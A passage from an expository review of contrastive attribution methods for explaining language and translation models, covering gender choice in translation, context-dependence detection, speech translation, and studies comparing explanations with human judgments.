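A similar test for foils would remove the words with the highest average scores for a group of foils and measure the target's lead over foils inside and outside that group. If "a" is the evidence for number, replacing it with "the" should reduce the lead of "page" over "pages" and "icons", but not its lead over "sheet". The test should include some plural nouns left out of the k-means clustering, because a real distinction between singular and plural should extend to them.

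## Gender and context in translation

English uses "it" for any object, whereas French normally requires "il" for a masculine noun and "elle" for a feminine one. A model that translates "it" into French has to choose between the two, and the other pronoun is an obvious foil. Translation therefore makes it much easier to tell which alternative a reader has in mind. The source sentence also fixes most of the meaning, so fewer words are plausible at each position than in open-ended writing.

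### Source sentence and partial translation

A translation model has two inputs, the source sentence and the part of the translation it has already written. In the usual design, one network, the encoder, reads the source sentence, and another, the decoder, writes the translation token by token. Yin and Neubig call the two inputs $x^e$ and $x^d$ and compute scores for both. The contrastive gradient for a source token is

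$$g^*(x^e_i) = \nabla_{x^e_i} \big( \ell_t(x^e, x^d) - \ell_f(x^e, x^d) \big)$$

and the one for a token of the partial translation has $x^d_i$ in place of $x^e_i$. Gradient norm and gradient times input follow from these as before. Erasure removes a token from one text and leaves the other text complete.

In their main example, the English sentence is "I ordered a new vase and it arrived today", and the model has written "J'ai commandé un nouveau vase et". The next word is "il". With gradient times input, the English word "vase" supported "il" whether or not there was a foil. With "elle" as the foil, the French words "nouveau vase" supported it too. This is what a French speaker would expect, because the adjective would be "nouvelle" with a feminine noun. (French also has a feminine noun "vase", which means mud, so the adjective really does help.)

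The foil brought out French words in other examples as well:

| English sentence | Target / foil | French words that stood out only with the foil |
|---|---|---|
| You cannot bring your dog here. | votre / ton | Vous, pouvez |
| I liked school because I learned a lot there. | apprenais / ai | aimais |
| I like my old notebook better than my new notebook. | carnet / ordinateur | carnet |

"Votre" and "ton" both mean "your", but "votre" is the polite form. The English sentence doesn't show which is right, so its support for the two should largely cancel, while "Vous" at the start of the translation shows that "votre" is correct. Yin and Neubig's five examples illustrate the idea well but are too few to show how often a foil helps.

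In translation, evidence is also usually shared among several words. Shared evidence caused trouble for erasure in the "Many teenagers" example, and it can do so here. The evidence for "il" is in the English "vase" and in the French "un", "nouveau" and "vase". If we erase any one of these, its score may be close to zero because the other three remain.

### Finding the words that depend on context

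The noun that "it" refers to is often in an earlier sentence. Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*, present a method called PECoRe for such cases. Grammar tests fix the output word in advance, but PECoRe also has to find the output words that depend on earlier sentences. Their example is the French question "Sont-elles à l'hôtel ?" ("Are they at the hotel?"), where "elles" is the feminine "they". The method works as follows:

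1. The model translates the sentence with the earlier sentences in its input.
2. The program removes the earlier sentences, feeds the model the same translation, and measures how the probabilities change at each token.
3. It selects the tokens where the change is unusually large, in the main tests more than one standard deviation above the average for that example. Here it selects "elles".
4. It keeps the translation up to that point, "Sont-", and lets the model continue without the earlier sentences. The model writes "ils", the masculine "they", which becomes the foil.
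5. An attribution method scores the words of the earlier sentences for the difference between the two predictions, and the program selects the highest-scoring words as cues.

Keeping "Sont-" in the fourth step matters because the model would otherwise have written "Ils sont à l'hôtel ?". That sentence has a different word order, so comparing the two outputs position by position would pair "Sont" with "Ils".

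For the last step, Sarti and colleagues tried contrastive gradient norm with two quantities. One is the probability of "elles" with the context minus the probability without it. The second probability comes from a run that doesn't contain the context, so its gradient with respect to any context word is zero. The cues therefore get the same scores as in an ordinary explanation of the probability of "elles". This may make little difference here, because an explanation of a single probability already contrasts the word with a mix of the alternatives, and after "Sont-" that mix is probably mostly "ils".

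The other quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the context shifts the whole distribution. If $p_v$ is the probability of word $v$ with the context and $q_v$ its probability without it, then

$$D = \sum_v p_v \log \frac{p_v}{q_v}$$

Because the $p_v$ always add up to 1, the gradient with respect to a context word $c$ simplifies to

$$\nabla_c D = \sum_v \log \frac{p_v}{q_v} \, \nabla_c \, p_v$$

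Words that the context made more likely, such as "elles", have a positive weight, and words that it made less likely, such as "ils", have a negative one. The weights therefore contrast the two groups of words without anyone having to choose a foil.

### How well PECoRe matches marked cues

Sarti and colleagues tested PECoRe on English–French examples in which people had marked the context-dependent words and the cues. The SCAT+ set has 250 examples from film and television subtitles, all with a pronoun that refers back to an earlier sentence. The DiscEval-MT set has 400 handwritten examples, some with pronouns and some with ambiguous words. In "Hand me that bow", for instance, "bow" should be translated as "arc" after a sentence about shooting and as "ruban" after one about wrapping a present.

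Three translation models were trained to use up to four earlier sentences as context. The table shows how often the largest bilingual model, OpusMT Large, got the marked word right.

| Test set | Before this training | After | After, but only with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAT+ | 16% | 83% | 58% |
| DiscEval-MT, pronouns | 41% | 68% | 31% |
| DiscEval-MT, word choice | 31% | 38% | 10% |

On SCAT+, the trained model got 25% of the examples right even without the context, often because it wrote masculine pronouns by default. The marked cue didn't affect the word chosen in those examples, so an explanation that ignored it wouldn't be wrong. Sarti and colleagues therefore focused on the last column when they tested the search for context-dependent words.

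KL divergence found these words as well as, or better than, measures that use only the probability of the word the model wrote. The share of the total attribution that went to the context did poorly. Some of the apparent errors were correct. PECoRe selected polite and familiar forms of "you" that followed from earlier sentences, but the SCAT+ annotators had looked only at gender, so the measured agreement is probably too low.

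The two gradient scores found the cues most reliably across the datasets, though their agreement with the marked cues varied widely between examples. The strongest alternative was the single attention head that best matched the marked cues. However, choosing that head requires already knowing the marked cues, and its agreement fell the most when PECoRe had to find the output words by itself.

That change also lowered agreement more for pronouns than for word choice, even though the models had trained on similar pronoun examples. Tests that supply the output word in advance may therefore make explanations look more plausible than they are in practice, especially on examples similar to the training data.

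### Mistakes that come from the context

Sarti and colleagues then ran PECoRe on unannotated Wikipedia passages. In one passage, a crowd of market women forces a king and Madame Elizabeth back to Paris. In the next sentence, "they" means the king and Elizabeth, and the translation should be "ils" because French uses the masculine for mixed groups. The model wrote "ils" without the context and "elles" with it, and PECoRe traced the error to the mention of the market women.

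Another model correctly translated "reindeer" as "rennes" when it saw only one sentence. With context, it repeated its earlier mistranslation, "renards" (foxes). It also turned the rugby score 26-00 into "26:00" after a sentence that gave a time as 10:00. A test based on grammar rules would be unlikely to cover such an error.

The comparison with and without context shows that the earlier sentences caused these errors, but not which words in them were responsible. PECoRe relies on the gradient scores for that. "Madame Elizabeth" is also feminine and could have contributed to "elles". Changing the market women to market men would be a simple test.

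### Ambiguous sentences

Each of these examples has one right translation, but often the source leaves the gender open. "Writer" in an English sentence may refer to a man or a woman, while German normally requires "Schriftsteller" or "Schriftstellerin". In *What Triggers my Model?*, Hackenbuchner, Tezcan and Daems (2025) asked which other words in the sentence affect the choice. They started with German and added Spanish in a revised version presented in May 2026.

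The study used 60 natural English sentences, averaging about 20 words, that each mention one person of unstated gender. The translation model OPUS-MT made the person masculine in 88% of the German translations and 83% of the Spanish ones. Hackenbuchner then rewrote each translation by hand with the opposite gender as the foil. In an earlier study, 20 people had marked the words in each sentence that affected their impression of the person's gender. The majority impression was feminine for a third of the sentences.

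The scores are contrastive gradient norms from Inseq, calculated on probabilities at the first token where the two translations differ. That token is often an article, such as "der" against "die". The model has not yet written the noun at that point, and "die" could also begin "die Person" or a plural, so the foil is somewhat broader than the feminine form of the same noun.

Hackenbuchner and colleagues rescaled the scores in each sentence to add up to 1. They then removed articles, punctuation and the word for the person, and added up the scores of tokens that belong to one word. Since no standard rule says how high a score must be to count, they tried four. They measured the overlap with people's marks as precision:

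$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{selected words that people marked}}{\text{all selected words}}$$

The table gives the highest precision that each rule reached.

| Words selected | German | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring 5% of words | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Highest-scoring word only | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Every word with a score of at least 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Fewest words that make up a set share of the sentence's total score | 0.82 | 0.90 |

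The last rule, with a share of 15%, gave the best result overall, an average of 0.85 over both languages. The first two rules give the same result because 5% of a 20-word sentence is one word. For German, 0.82 means people had marked the top word in 49 of the 60 sentences.

These numbers are high partly because they count a word as marked if just one of 20 people marked it. When Hackenbuchner and colleagues required two people, the best precision fell to 0.69 for German and 0.78 for Spanish. The more serious problem is that they didn't compare the selected words with randomly chosen ones. In the first version of the paper, overlap for German fell only from 83% to 75% when the selected words made up half of the total score instead of a fifth. If most words in this longer list were marked, people probably marked a large part of each sentence, and random words would also have scored well.

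The selected words and the words people marked differed in kind more than their overlap suggests. Nouns and verbs made up about 61% of the words selected for each language, whereas people most often marked proper nouns and adjectives. About 42% of the selected words were directly linked to the person in the sentence's grammatical structure, while the words people marked were spread more evenly over near and distant links. This may be partly because people sometimes marked whole phrases, which the study split into words.

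Gradient norm also has no sign. For a sentence about a scotch maker and "a consumer who might otherwise just toss that bottle away", the highest-scoring word was "scotch". The score would be the same whether "scotch" favoured the masculine or the feminine form, so it doesn't show that an association between whisky and men influenced the translation. A word that people marked could therefore have affected the model in the opposite direction. Hackenbuchner and colleagues don't claim that their explanations are faithful.

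*Explaining GAND* (Hackenbuchner, Degraeuwe and colleagues, 2026) introduces a larger set of English sentences for studying how context influences gender in translation. According to the dataset's description on AlphaNeural, the sentences come from film subtitles and web text, and the team filtered them by program and by hand to keep only those that leave the person's gender completely open. The team translated a subset into two languages with grammatical gender, wrote the opposite-gender versions (the foils) by hand and computed attribution scores, much as in the earlier study. They probably did this only for a subset because writing foils by hand is slow.

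### Whole words in speech translation

When someone says "I am curious", an Italian translation needs "curioso" for a man and "curiosa" for a woman. The speaker's voice can provide evidence of gender that the written sentence lacks. *The Unheard Alternative* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) introduced contrastive explanations for models that turn speech into text. The method shows which regions of the spectrogram, a picture of how strong each frequency is at each moment, influenced the choice between two words. It repeatedly blanks out random sets of regions and averages the effect on the two words.

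Conti and colleagues first had to score whole words, because the model writes pieces of words. The Italian "professore" (male professor) might consist of "professor" and "e", and "professoressa" (female professor) of the same two pieces followed by "ssa". Multiplying the probabilities of the pieces gives the chance of writing "professore" or any longer word that begins with it, including the feminine form. They therefore also require the next token to start a new word or be a punctuation mark. If the model writes "professor" and "e" with a probability of 0.6, then adds "ssa" a third of the time and otherwise ends the word, the masculine form has a probability of 0.4, not 0.6, and the feminine form has 0.2. Averaging the scores of the pieces, a common method for text, does not account for these longer words.

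Conti and colleagues also rejected the usual difference score, contrastive erasure calculated on probabilities, which subtracts the fall in the foil's probability from the fall in the target's. When the target is far more likely than the foil, the foil's fall is often so small that the score is almost the same as it would be without a foil. They instead used a relative score, which Jacovi and colleagues had used for classifiers. It measures the change in the target's share of the combined probability of target and foil.

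The table illustrates the difference with invented numbers. One region contains the spoken word "curious" and the other contains a cue to the speaker's gender.

| Region blanked out | P(curiosa) | P(curioso) | Difference score | Relative score | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.006 | – | – | – |
| The word "curious" | 0.06 | 0.0006 | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |
| The gender cue | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 3.5 |

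The difference score ranks the word "curious" higher, although "curiosa" is still exactly 100 times as likely as "curioso" when "curious" is blanked out. The relative score gives "curious" a zero.

The last column shows that the problem comes from using probabilities, not from subtracting. Subtracting log-probabilities, which is the same as subtracting logits for single tokens, also gives the word "curious" a score of zero. Conti and colleagues' criticism therefore applies to a common version of the contrastive score, but not to the logit difference. The logit difference, or log-odds, could even be the better choice when the model's confidence is very high, because the target's share of the pair's probability then barely moves. The paper's main comparison doesn't include it.

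The tests covered words that refer to the speaker, using recordings from MuST-SHE, a collection of talks with translations into French, Italian and Spanish. For French, maps from the difference score correlated at 0.93 with maps made without a foil, compared with 0.33 for the relative score. Conti and colleagues then deleted the highest-scoring regions and measured how often the model still wrote the word in either gender, and how often the gender of those words changed.

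With the difference score, deleting 2% of the spectrogram left fewer than 20% of the words in either masculine or feminine form, so the regions it found were needed to produce the word at all. With the relative score, deleting 20% still left more than 30% of the words. Deleting the top 5% changed more than 70% of the surviving feminine words to masculine. These regions therefore seem to contain something the model uses for gender, and this result is stronger evidence of that than agreement with people's marks. The study doesn't establish whether the model is using the pitch of the voice or something else. According to Hackenbuchner and colleagues, later work by the same team found that the model uses first-person pronouns such as "I" to link the gendered word to the speaker.

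Conti and colleagues point out that a model that infers gender from the voice may work poorly for transgender speakers and people with voice disorders.

### When masculine is the default

When Conti and colleagues deleted the top regions, only about 30% of the surviving masculine words became feminine. They suggest that the model writes the masculine unless something in the recording favours the feminine, so there would be no masculine cue to delete. The training data fits this explanation, since it had twice as many male speakers as female ones. But models of another design showed a smaller gap between the two genders, so the default may not be equally strong in every model. A strong default also makes the 70% for feminine words less impressive, because almost any damage to the recording might push the model back to the masculine. To be convincing, that 70% needs to be well above the rate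 for deleting random regions of the same size.

Other studies have found such a default in text. In their paper on Inseq, Sarti and colleagues had a model translate Turkish sentences about occupations that use the pronoun "o", which can mean "he", "she" or "it". The model chose "she" in 5 of 49 translations. *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (2025) uses pairs of sentences in which only a pronoun shows whether, say, a librarian is a man or a woman. Three translation models rarely got both sentences of a pair right, so a correct masculine translation is weak evidence that a model used the pronoun.

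A model can also default to masculine forms when it has information about the speaker's gender. *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* (2025) reports cases where a simple classifier could identify a speaker as a woman from the model's internal vectors, but the model still translated her description of herself as masculine. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) finds that decoder-only models, the design of most chatbots, don't generally handle gender better than older encoder–decoder models, though instruction tuning weakens the masculine default.

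This creates a problem for attribution scores. Suppose a model favours the masculine by 2 logits in almost every sentence. The context then explains very little of the choice, but an attribution method will still rank one of the words first. If the scores are also rescaled to add up to 1, as in Hackenbuchner and colleagues' study, a sentence in which the context decided the gender looks the same as one in which it hardly mattered. With 88% of the German translations masculine, the context could have hardly mattered in many of the sentences. The scores before rescaling would help to separate the two cases, as would replacing "scotch" with "tea" and checking whether the model's preference for the masculine changes.

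## Agreement with human judgments

Researchers have compared contrastive explanations with human judgment in two ways. Some show people the scores an explanation gives to the input words and ask them to predict what the model wrote, which tests whether the explanation is useful. Others have people mark the words that justify an answer, then compare those marks with the scores, which tests whether the explanation is plausible. An explanation can do well on one test and badly on the other.

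### Predicting GPT-2's choice

Yin and Neubig recruited ten graduate students in machine learning. On each trial, a student saw the beginning of a sentence and two possible next words, usually with a colour-coded explanation. The student guessed which word GPT-2 had given the higher probability, then said whether the explanation had been useful.

The study used 20 pairs of words that are easy to confuse. Ten came from BLiMP, such as "is" and "are" or "actor" and "actress". The other ten were pairs that GPT-2 itself mixed up in Wikipedia text, such as "wine" and "grape" or "son" and "brother". To find them, Yin and Neubig took every place where the real next word was $a$, added up the probabilities that GPT-2 gave to $b$, and divided by the number of sentences. Calling the result $P(a \to b)$, the confusion score of a pair is

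$$C(a, b) = \min \big( P(a \to b), \; P(b \to a) \big)$$

Taking the smaller value keeps out pairs in which a common word often replaces a rare one but not the reverse.

Each student worked through ten pairs, seeing 40 sentences in a row and one randomly chosen type of explanation for each pair. This gave 4,000 answers, or 800 for each of the five conditions. GPT-2 had given a higher probability to the correct next word in half of the sentences and to the wrong one in the other half, so a student who always chose the correct word would have scored 50%.

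| Explanation | Correct guesses | When GPT-2 was right | When GPT-2 was wrong | Called useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 74.5% | 48.3% | – |
| Gradient times input, ordinary | 64.0% | 78.3% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Gradient times input, contrastive | 65.6% | 79.0% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Erasure, ordinary | 63.1% | 79.0% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Erasure, contrastive | 64.6% | 77.0% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

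The foil raised accuracy by about 1.5 points for both methods, which is 12 or 13 answers out of 800. With 1,600 answers on each side of the comparison, the raw difference has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Yin and Neubig fitted a statistical model that allows for differences between students and between word pairs, and estimated the effect at 1.5 points with p = 0.050, right at the usual threshold for significance. For that p-value, the adjustment must have more than halved the standard error, which is a lot to expect when every answer is simply right or wrong. The estimate is hard to check because the paper gives one effect for "the explanation method" without explaining how the model coded the five conditions.

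The paper's tables are also inconsistent about when the foil helped. In the raw percentages, it improved guesses by an average of 3.8 points when GPT-2 was wrong and made them very slightly worse when GPT-2 was right. The statistical model instead shows a gain of 2.6 points when GPT-2 was right (p = 0.005) and a loss of 1.0 when it was wrong (p = 0.46). Adjusting for students and word pairs could shift these numbers, but it is surprising that both effects changed sign. The inconsistency matters because someone debugging a model mostly wants to understand its mistakes.

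The effect on perceived usefulness is much clearer, an estimated 6.3 points with p below 0.001. Nearly all of it comes from erasure, where students called 46.5% of the ordinary explanations useful and 64.9% of the contrastive ones. Ordinary erasure may have looked unhelpful because removing a word often shifts the logits of the whole vocabulary, which would highlight words that have nothing to do with the choice. But students who saw the ordinary erasure explanations guessed almost as well as the others, so whether students found an explanation useful had little to do with whether it helped them.

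Within each condition, students did better on the sentences where they called the explanation useful. For contrastive erasure, they got 70.5% of these right and 53.7% of the rest. Yin and Neubig take this as a sign that people can recognise a useful explanation to some extent. Another possible reason is that some sentences are easy, and an explanation looks useful when it confirms what the reader already thought. Most errors came from sentences where no word favours either option, though an attribution method will still colour some of the words. Accuracy was lowest for the pairs "son" and "brother", "fast" and "super", and "black" and "green".

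### Reading the answer from the colours

All the students saw both candidate words, so those with ordinary explanations knew the foil too. Only the calculation behind the colours differed. This makes the comparison fair, but it probably understates the benefit for a user who sees a single output and has to guess what the explanation is contrasting it with.

Contrastive scores can also reveal GPT-2's choice. Suppose the options are "barking" and "crying", and "dog" is red, which means it supported the choice. Anyone who knows that dogs bark can infer that GPT-2 chose "barking", because "dog" would have been blue if it had chosen "crying". For this reason, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal had suggested in 2020 that such studies should hide some kinds of explanation during the test. Yin and Neubig kept the explanations visible because they wanted to know whether an explanation helps with the sentence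 it explains, and they argued that scores over input words can't easily reveal the output. That seems doubtful when the scores can be positive or negative. Still, if the colours had reliably revealed the choice, accuracy would have been far above 65.6%. Either the scores often didn't follow the associations that people expect, or the students didn't read them this way.

Predicting what the model will do with a different input is a harder test, because the explanation doesn't describe that input. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested this using GPT-4's explanations of its own answers to yes-or-no questions. A participant might learn how GPT-4 answered "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" and then predict its answer for a sports car. The study used 50 questions with seven altered versions of each, and people predicted more accurately with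 the explanations than without. When language models made the predictions, the weaker one gained about 30 percentage points and the stronger one about 15, because the stronger one already predicted well without explanations. The same might be true of people, in which case explanations would be less likely to help students of machine learning.

A later study suggests that isolated tokens help much less than written explanations in predicting a model's answers. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, had GPT-5-mini predict how three small models would answer a second question about a passage, given an explanation of each model's answer to the first. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of exactly right predictions.

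| Explanation of the first answer | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important token | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Most important sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

The scores did not compare the chosen token with an alternative (a foil), and the predictor was a program that received only a statement naming the top token. Yin and Neubig's students saw the colours on the sentence itself, which is a much better way to present them. The result is therefore a reason to be careful about taking tokens out of context, but it isn't evidence against coloured text.

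As a control, that study also showed GPT-5-mini Llama's reasoning and had it predict the other two models' answers. It still gained 18.2 points on average, compared with 24.0 when it predicted Llama's own. Most of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage, and only a small part from information about Llama. It would be worth running a similar control for contrastive scores, by showing students GPT-Neo's scores and asking them to predict GPT-2's output. If they did as well as with GPT-2's own scores, the colours would be helping them to read the sentence rather than to understand the model.

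### The words that people mark

Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, asked whether contrastive scores resemble human explanations more than ordinary scores do. They used 100 short biographies of psychologists, surgeons, nurses, dentists and physicians. Three paid annotators marked the words in each biography that answered "why is this person described as a surgeon?", and three marked the words that answered "why a surgeon rather than a physician?", or similar questions for other occupations. A word counted as part of the human explanation if at least two of the three had marked it.

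Annotators marked about four words per biography when given a foil and about eight when not. One biography mentions a medical degree, training in facial plastic and reconstructive surgery, and otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat medicine). Annotators without a foil marked "medical degree" and "Otolaryngology", but those asked to explain "surgeon" rather than "physician" left both out. Omitting the degree makes sense, since physicians have one too.

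The instructions and screening may account for some of the difference. Both groups had to mark every word that answered their question, but only the contrastive group had to leave out words that would support the foil. Eberle and colleagues also ran a trial round for the contrastive group and dropped people who agreed poorly with the others. More careful annotators with stricter instructions would probably mark fewer words even if the foil had no effect on how they thought.

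To compare two sets of marks, the study used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of words that both sets include or both leave out, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each set kept its size but its words were chosen at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

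Kappa between the two kinds of question ranged from 0.40 to 0.73 depending on the occupation. Annotators who answered the same question agreed about as much. Agreement was highest for dentists, whose biographies nearly always contain an obvious word like "dental", and lowest for physicians, whose biographies often have no such word. Eberle and colleagues conclude that the foil made people more selective but didn't necessarily make them choose different words.

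A small calculation supports this reading. Suppose people mark eight words of a 60-word biography without a foil, and four of the same eight with a foil. The two sets agree on 56 words, so $p_o$ is 0.93, and $p_e$ is 0.82. Kappa is then only 0.63, although every word marked with the foil was also marked without it. The study's values are therefore about what we would expect if people mostly kept the strongest half of their original evidence.

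Eberle and colleagues then compared people's marks with scores from three models they had fine-tuned to recognise the occupation (RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5). For most of the comparison they used layer-wise relevance propagation with constant attention weights. They took as many of the model's highest-scoring words as people had marked, and calculated kappa between the two sets. Over all occupations, agreement hardly depended on whether the people, the model or both had a foil, and the values for a given model mostly lay within 0.06 of each other. For physicians, ordinary scores matched people's marks somewhat better than contrastive ones did, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

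### Why a foil changes little with few labels

Before testing biographies, Eberle and colleagues tested film reviews and other short texts that a model labels positive or negative. The top words with and without a foil agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.99). The researchers suggest that when there are only two labels, an ordinary explanation already contrasts one label with the other.

The way classifiers learn makes this plausible. Training usually raises the right label's logit in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the label's current probability, and lowers every other label's logit in proportion to that label's probability. With two labels, these changes are equal in size, so whatever the model learns about a text tends to raise one logit and lower the other by the same amount. This makes $\ell_b \approx -\ell_a$ apart from a constant. The difference $\ell_a - \ell_b$ is then about $2\ell_a$,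 so adding the foil roughly doubles every score without changing the order.

With more labels the pushes still add up to zero. If the logits of $C$ labels do too, then

$$\ell_a \approx \frac{1}{C} \sum_{b \neq a} (\ell_a - \ell_b)$$

so an ordinary explanation of "nurse" is roughly an average of the contrasts with the four other occupations. Choosing one foil picks out a quarter of that average. The scores will change, but often not by much, since much of what separates a nurse from a surgeon also separates a nurse from a dentist.

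This applies to RoBERTa and GPT-2, because this study used both as classifiers, with one output logit per label. T5 instead generated the name of the occupation as a word, like a language model. Its training balances the logits over a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, so the ordinary score for "nurse" also includes evidence that the next word should be an occupation. Subtracting the logit of "surgeon" removes that shared evidence. The table shows how closely the two kinds of scores correlated over all the words of a text, for the small, base and large versions of each model.

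| Model | Biographies, 5 labels | Animal species, 8 labels |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.90, 0.88, 0.93 | 0.97, 0.99, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 | 0.76, 0.74, 0.78 | 0.72, 0.70, 0.86 |
| T5 | 0.38, 0.48, 0.62 | 0.68, 0.79, 0.54 |

On the biographies, the foil changed T5's scores far more than those of the other two models. Eberle and colleagues also found that it changed how concentrated the scores were in T5, but hardly did so in the others. They take this as support for using contrastive explanations with models that generate text. But in the second column, for articles about animals, the base version of T5 had a higher correlation than the base version of GPT-2, so generating the label can't be the whole explanation.

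A foil also changed the scores more when the model was unsure. For RoBERTa, the similarity between ordinary and contrastive scores correlated at 0.60 to 0.73 with the gap between the probabilities of the top two labels. This fits the idea of shared evidence, since much of the text often supports both labels when their probabilities are similar. In an example that Eberle and colleagues picked by hand, the ordinary explanation of "nurse" ranked "worked" first, while the contrastive one ranked "abortion" first.

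### How the two studies fit together

Yin and Neubig report that contrastive explanations are more useful to people than ordinary ones, while Eberle and colleagues find that they match people's marks no better. The two results are compatible because comparing only the top few words ignores the signs of the scores and everything below the cut-off. In the base version of T5, for example, contrastive and ordinary scores correlated at just 0.48 but agreed with people's marks about equally well. The foil had presumably changed the scores of many words without displacing the few that people care about most. Someone guessing between two words needs the signs to tell which of the two each coloured word supports.

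The tasks also differ in how much evidence the chosen answer and the foil share, which is the evidence a contrastive explanation removes. They share far more when GPT-2 chooses from its whole vocabulary than when a classifier chooses among five medical occupations.

Neither result is strong. A gain of 1.5 points is very small, and a difference in kappa of up to 0.06 on 100 biographies doesn't rule out a small advantage in either direction. The most direct comparison would use the same material for both tests. People could mark the words in "Can you stop the dog from" that explain "barking", and then those that explain "barking" rather than "crying", and researchers could compare each set of marks with GPT-2's scores. The grammar tests come close to this, but they use rules instead of people to mark the words.

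### Whether people explain contrastively

Much of the case for contrastive explanations rests on the claim that people naturally ask for and give explanations with an alternative in mind. Papers usually support this claim by citing Lipton and a 2019 review of the social sciences by Tim Miller. Buçinca and colleagues rely on both, as well as a study in which clinicians said they would like an AI system to compare its advice with the standard treatment. Eberle and colleagues point out that nobody had checked the claim against the words people mark as evidence. They conclude that people don't necessarily explain contrastively.

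Their data show that people who get no foil mark words that a specific foil would make irrelevant, but the theory doesn't claim that everyone has the same foil in mind. "Medical degree" doesn't distinguish a surgeon from a physician, but an annotator who marked it may have been contrasting the surgeon with a nurse, or with someone outside medicine. The instruction to mark all the evidence also discourages the selectivity that is the theory's main prediction, and that people show in ordinary conversation when they give only one or two causes.

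Besch and Gerstenberg's experiment, in which people largely agreed on the unstated alternative in a why-question, is better evidence on this point, though it tested how people understand questions rather than how they answer them. To test how people answer, researchers could ask annotators who were given no foil which alternative they had in mind. They could also collect marks for every possible foil and see which set most resembles the marks made without one. Eberle and colleagues add that marks show how people justify a decision after being told what it is, not how they would have reached it.

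Even if people explain contrastively, contrastive scores may not be a good way to explain a model to them. Someone explaining why a dog barks rather than cries picks one relevant fact and puts it in a sentence, whereas someone reading a text coloured by these scores has to work out the connection themselves.

### When the scores and people disagree

Low agreement with people can reveal bias in a model. In the biographies, people never marked words that show gender, such as "she", but the models' five highest-scoring words often included them. This happened most in GPT-2 and for nurses and surgeons, the two occupations with the most lopsided gender balance in the data. Eberle and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason GPT-2 agreed less with people than the other models did. If the scores are faithful, the disagreement reveals a bias, and a method that left these words out would have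 seemed more plausible but hidden that bias.

Tan and colleagues looked for this kind of disagreement when studying model failures. For each failure, they used the contrastive scores to check whether the model had given too little weight to words that a person would consider relevant, or too much to words that a person would not. In one case, the model had to write a function that lists the even digits between two numbers, $a$ and $b$, either of which could be the larger. The loop should start from the smaller number, so the next word should have been "min". Qwen3-0.6B wrote "a" instead, and the "a" in the first line of the function had one of the highest scores. That token contributed much less in the larger Qwen3-8B.

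The most common pattern on all four benchmarks was that the model gave too little weight to relevant words. On three of them, the scores over the input were enough to suggest a cause for most failures. On mathematics problems, a large share stayed unexplained even after Tan and colleagues had traced the scores through the layers. One example was a wrong digit in a rough value for $1.0175^{20}$, an arithmetic error that no word in the prompt could be expected to explain. Two of the researchers checked the interpretations independently, but they knew which token was wrong, which makes it easy to find a plausible explanation in text coloured by score. Their masking test is some reassurance, because masking about two of the top-scoring tokens was enough, on average, to make the model stop choosing the wrong token.

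Some disagreements are less informative. A 2026 version of *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) studied four instruction-tuned models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. On long news articles about forced labour, the tokens with the highest attribution scores were often the marker that begins a text, the name of a news agency or part of a web address, none of which is evidence. The scores may be faithful, since such markers matter to the model's internal workings, but they don't help a reader understand the decision. To deal with this, Tan and colleagues left special tokens out when they scaled the colours.

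In the same study, Brandl and Eberle asked the models to name the important words themselves. On English film reviews, the models' choices agreed moderately with people's marks, with kappas mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. On claims about climate change, the kappas were only 0.12 to 0.24, but the three human annotators reached 0.36 among themselves, so no method could have agreed with them very well. When they masked words in order of importance, Brandl and Eberle found that masking the models' choices reduced the lead of the right answer over the alternative faster than masking by attribution score did. This comparison favours the models' choices, because a search had ordered them by how much masking them reduced the lead, while the other words were masked in order of their attribution scores. Masking the models' choices in random order had a weaker effect.

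### Contrastive advice and human skill

The best evidence that a contrast helps people comes from an experiment that did not involve token scores. Buçinca and colleagues had people choose exercises for fictional characters. Advice with a predicted foil improved later unaided choices by 8 percentage points over advice without a foil, or about 0.4 of a task per person on the five-task test. The gain was significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.02).

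The calculation behind the advice resembles a contrastive attribution score. A linear model rated each exercise as a weighted sum of how well it matched the character's fitness, goals and preferences. The program subtracted the foil's contribution on each point from that of the recommended exercise, so the points on which both were equally good dropped out:

$$\Delta = w \circ g(x, \text{recommended}) - w \circ g(x, \text{foil})$$

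Here $g$ lists how well an exercise suits character $x$ on each point, $w$ holds the weights, and $\circ$ is elementwise multiplication. For Natalie, a retired woman who wants stronger muscles and more flexibility, pilates was better than resistance training on flexibility, and the contrastive advice focused on flexibility. The ordinary advice covered intensity, goals and preferences.

But participants never saw these numbers. GPT-4 turned them into sentences and added the missing facts, for instance that pilates lengthens muscles while resistance training mainly builds them. People could learn such facts and reuse them. Colouring the words in Natalie's description would have shown that "flexibility" mattered, but not why it favours pilates. The experiment also measured how well people did the task themselves, whereas Yin and Neubig measured how well people could predict a model. An explanation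 of a bad model could help people predict it while making them worse at the task.

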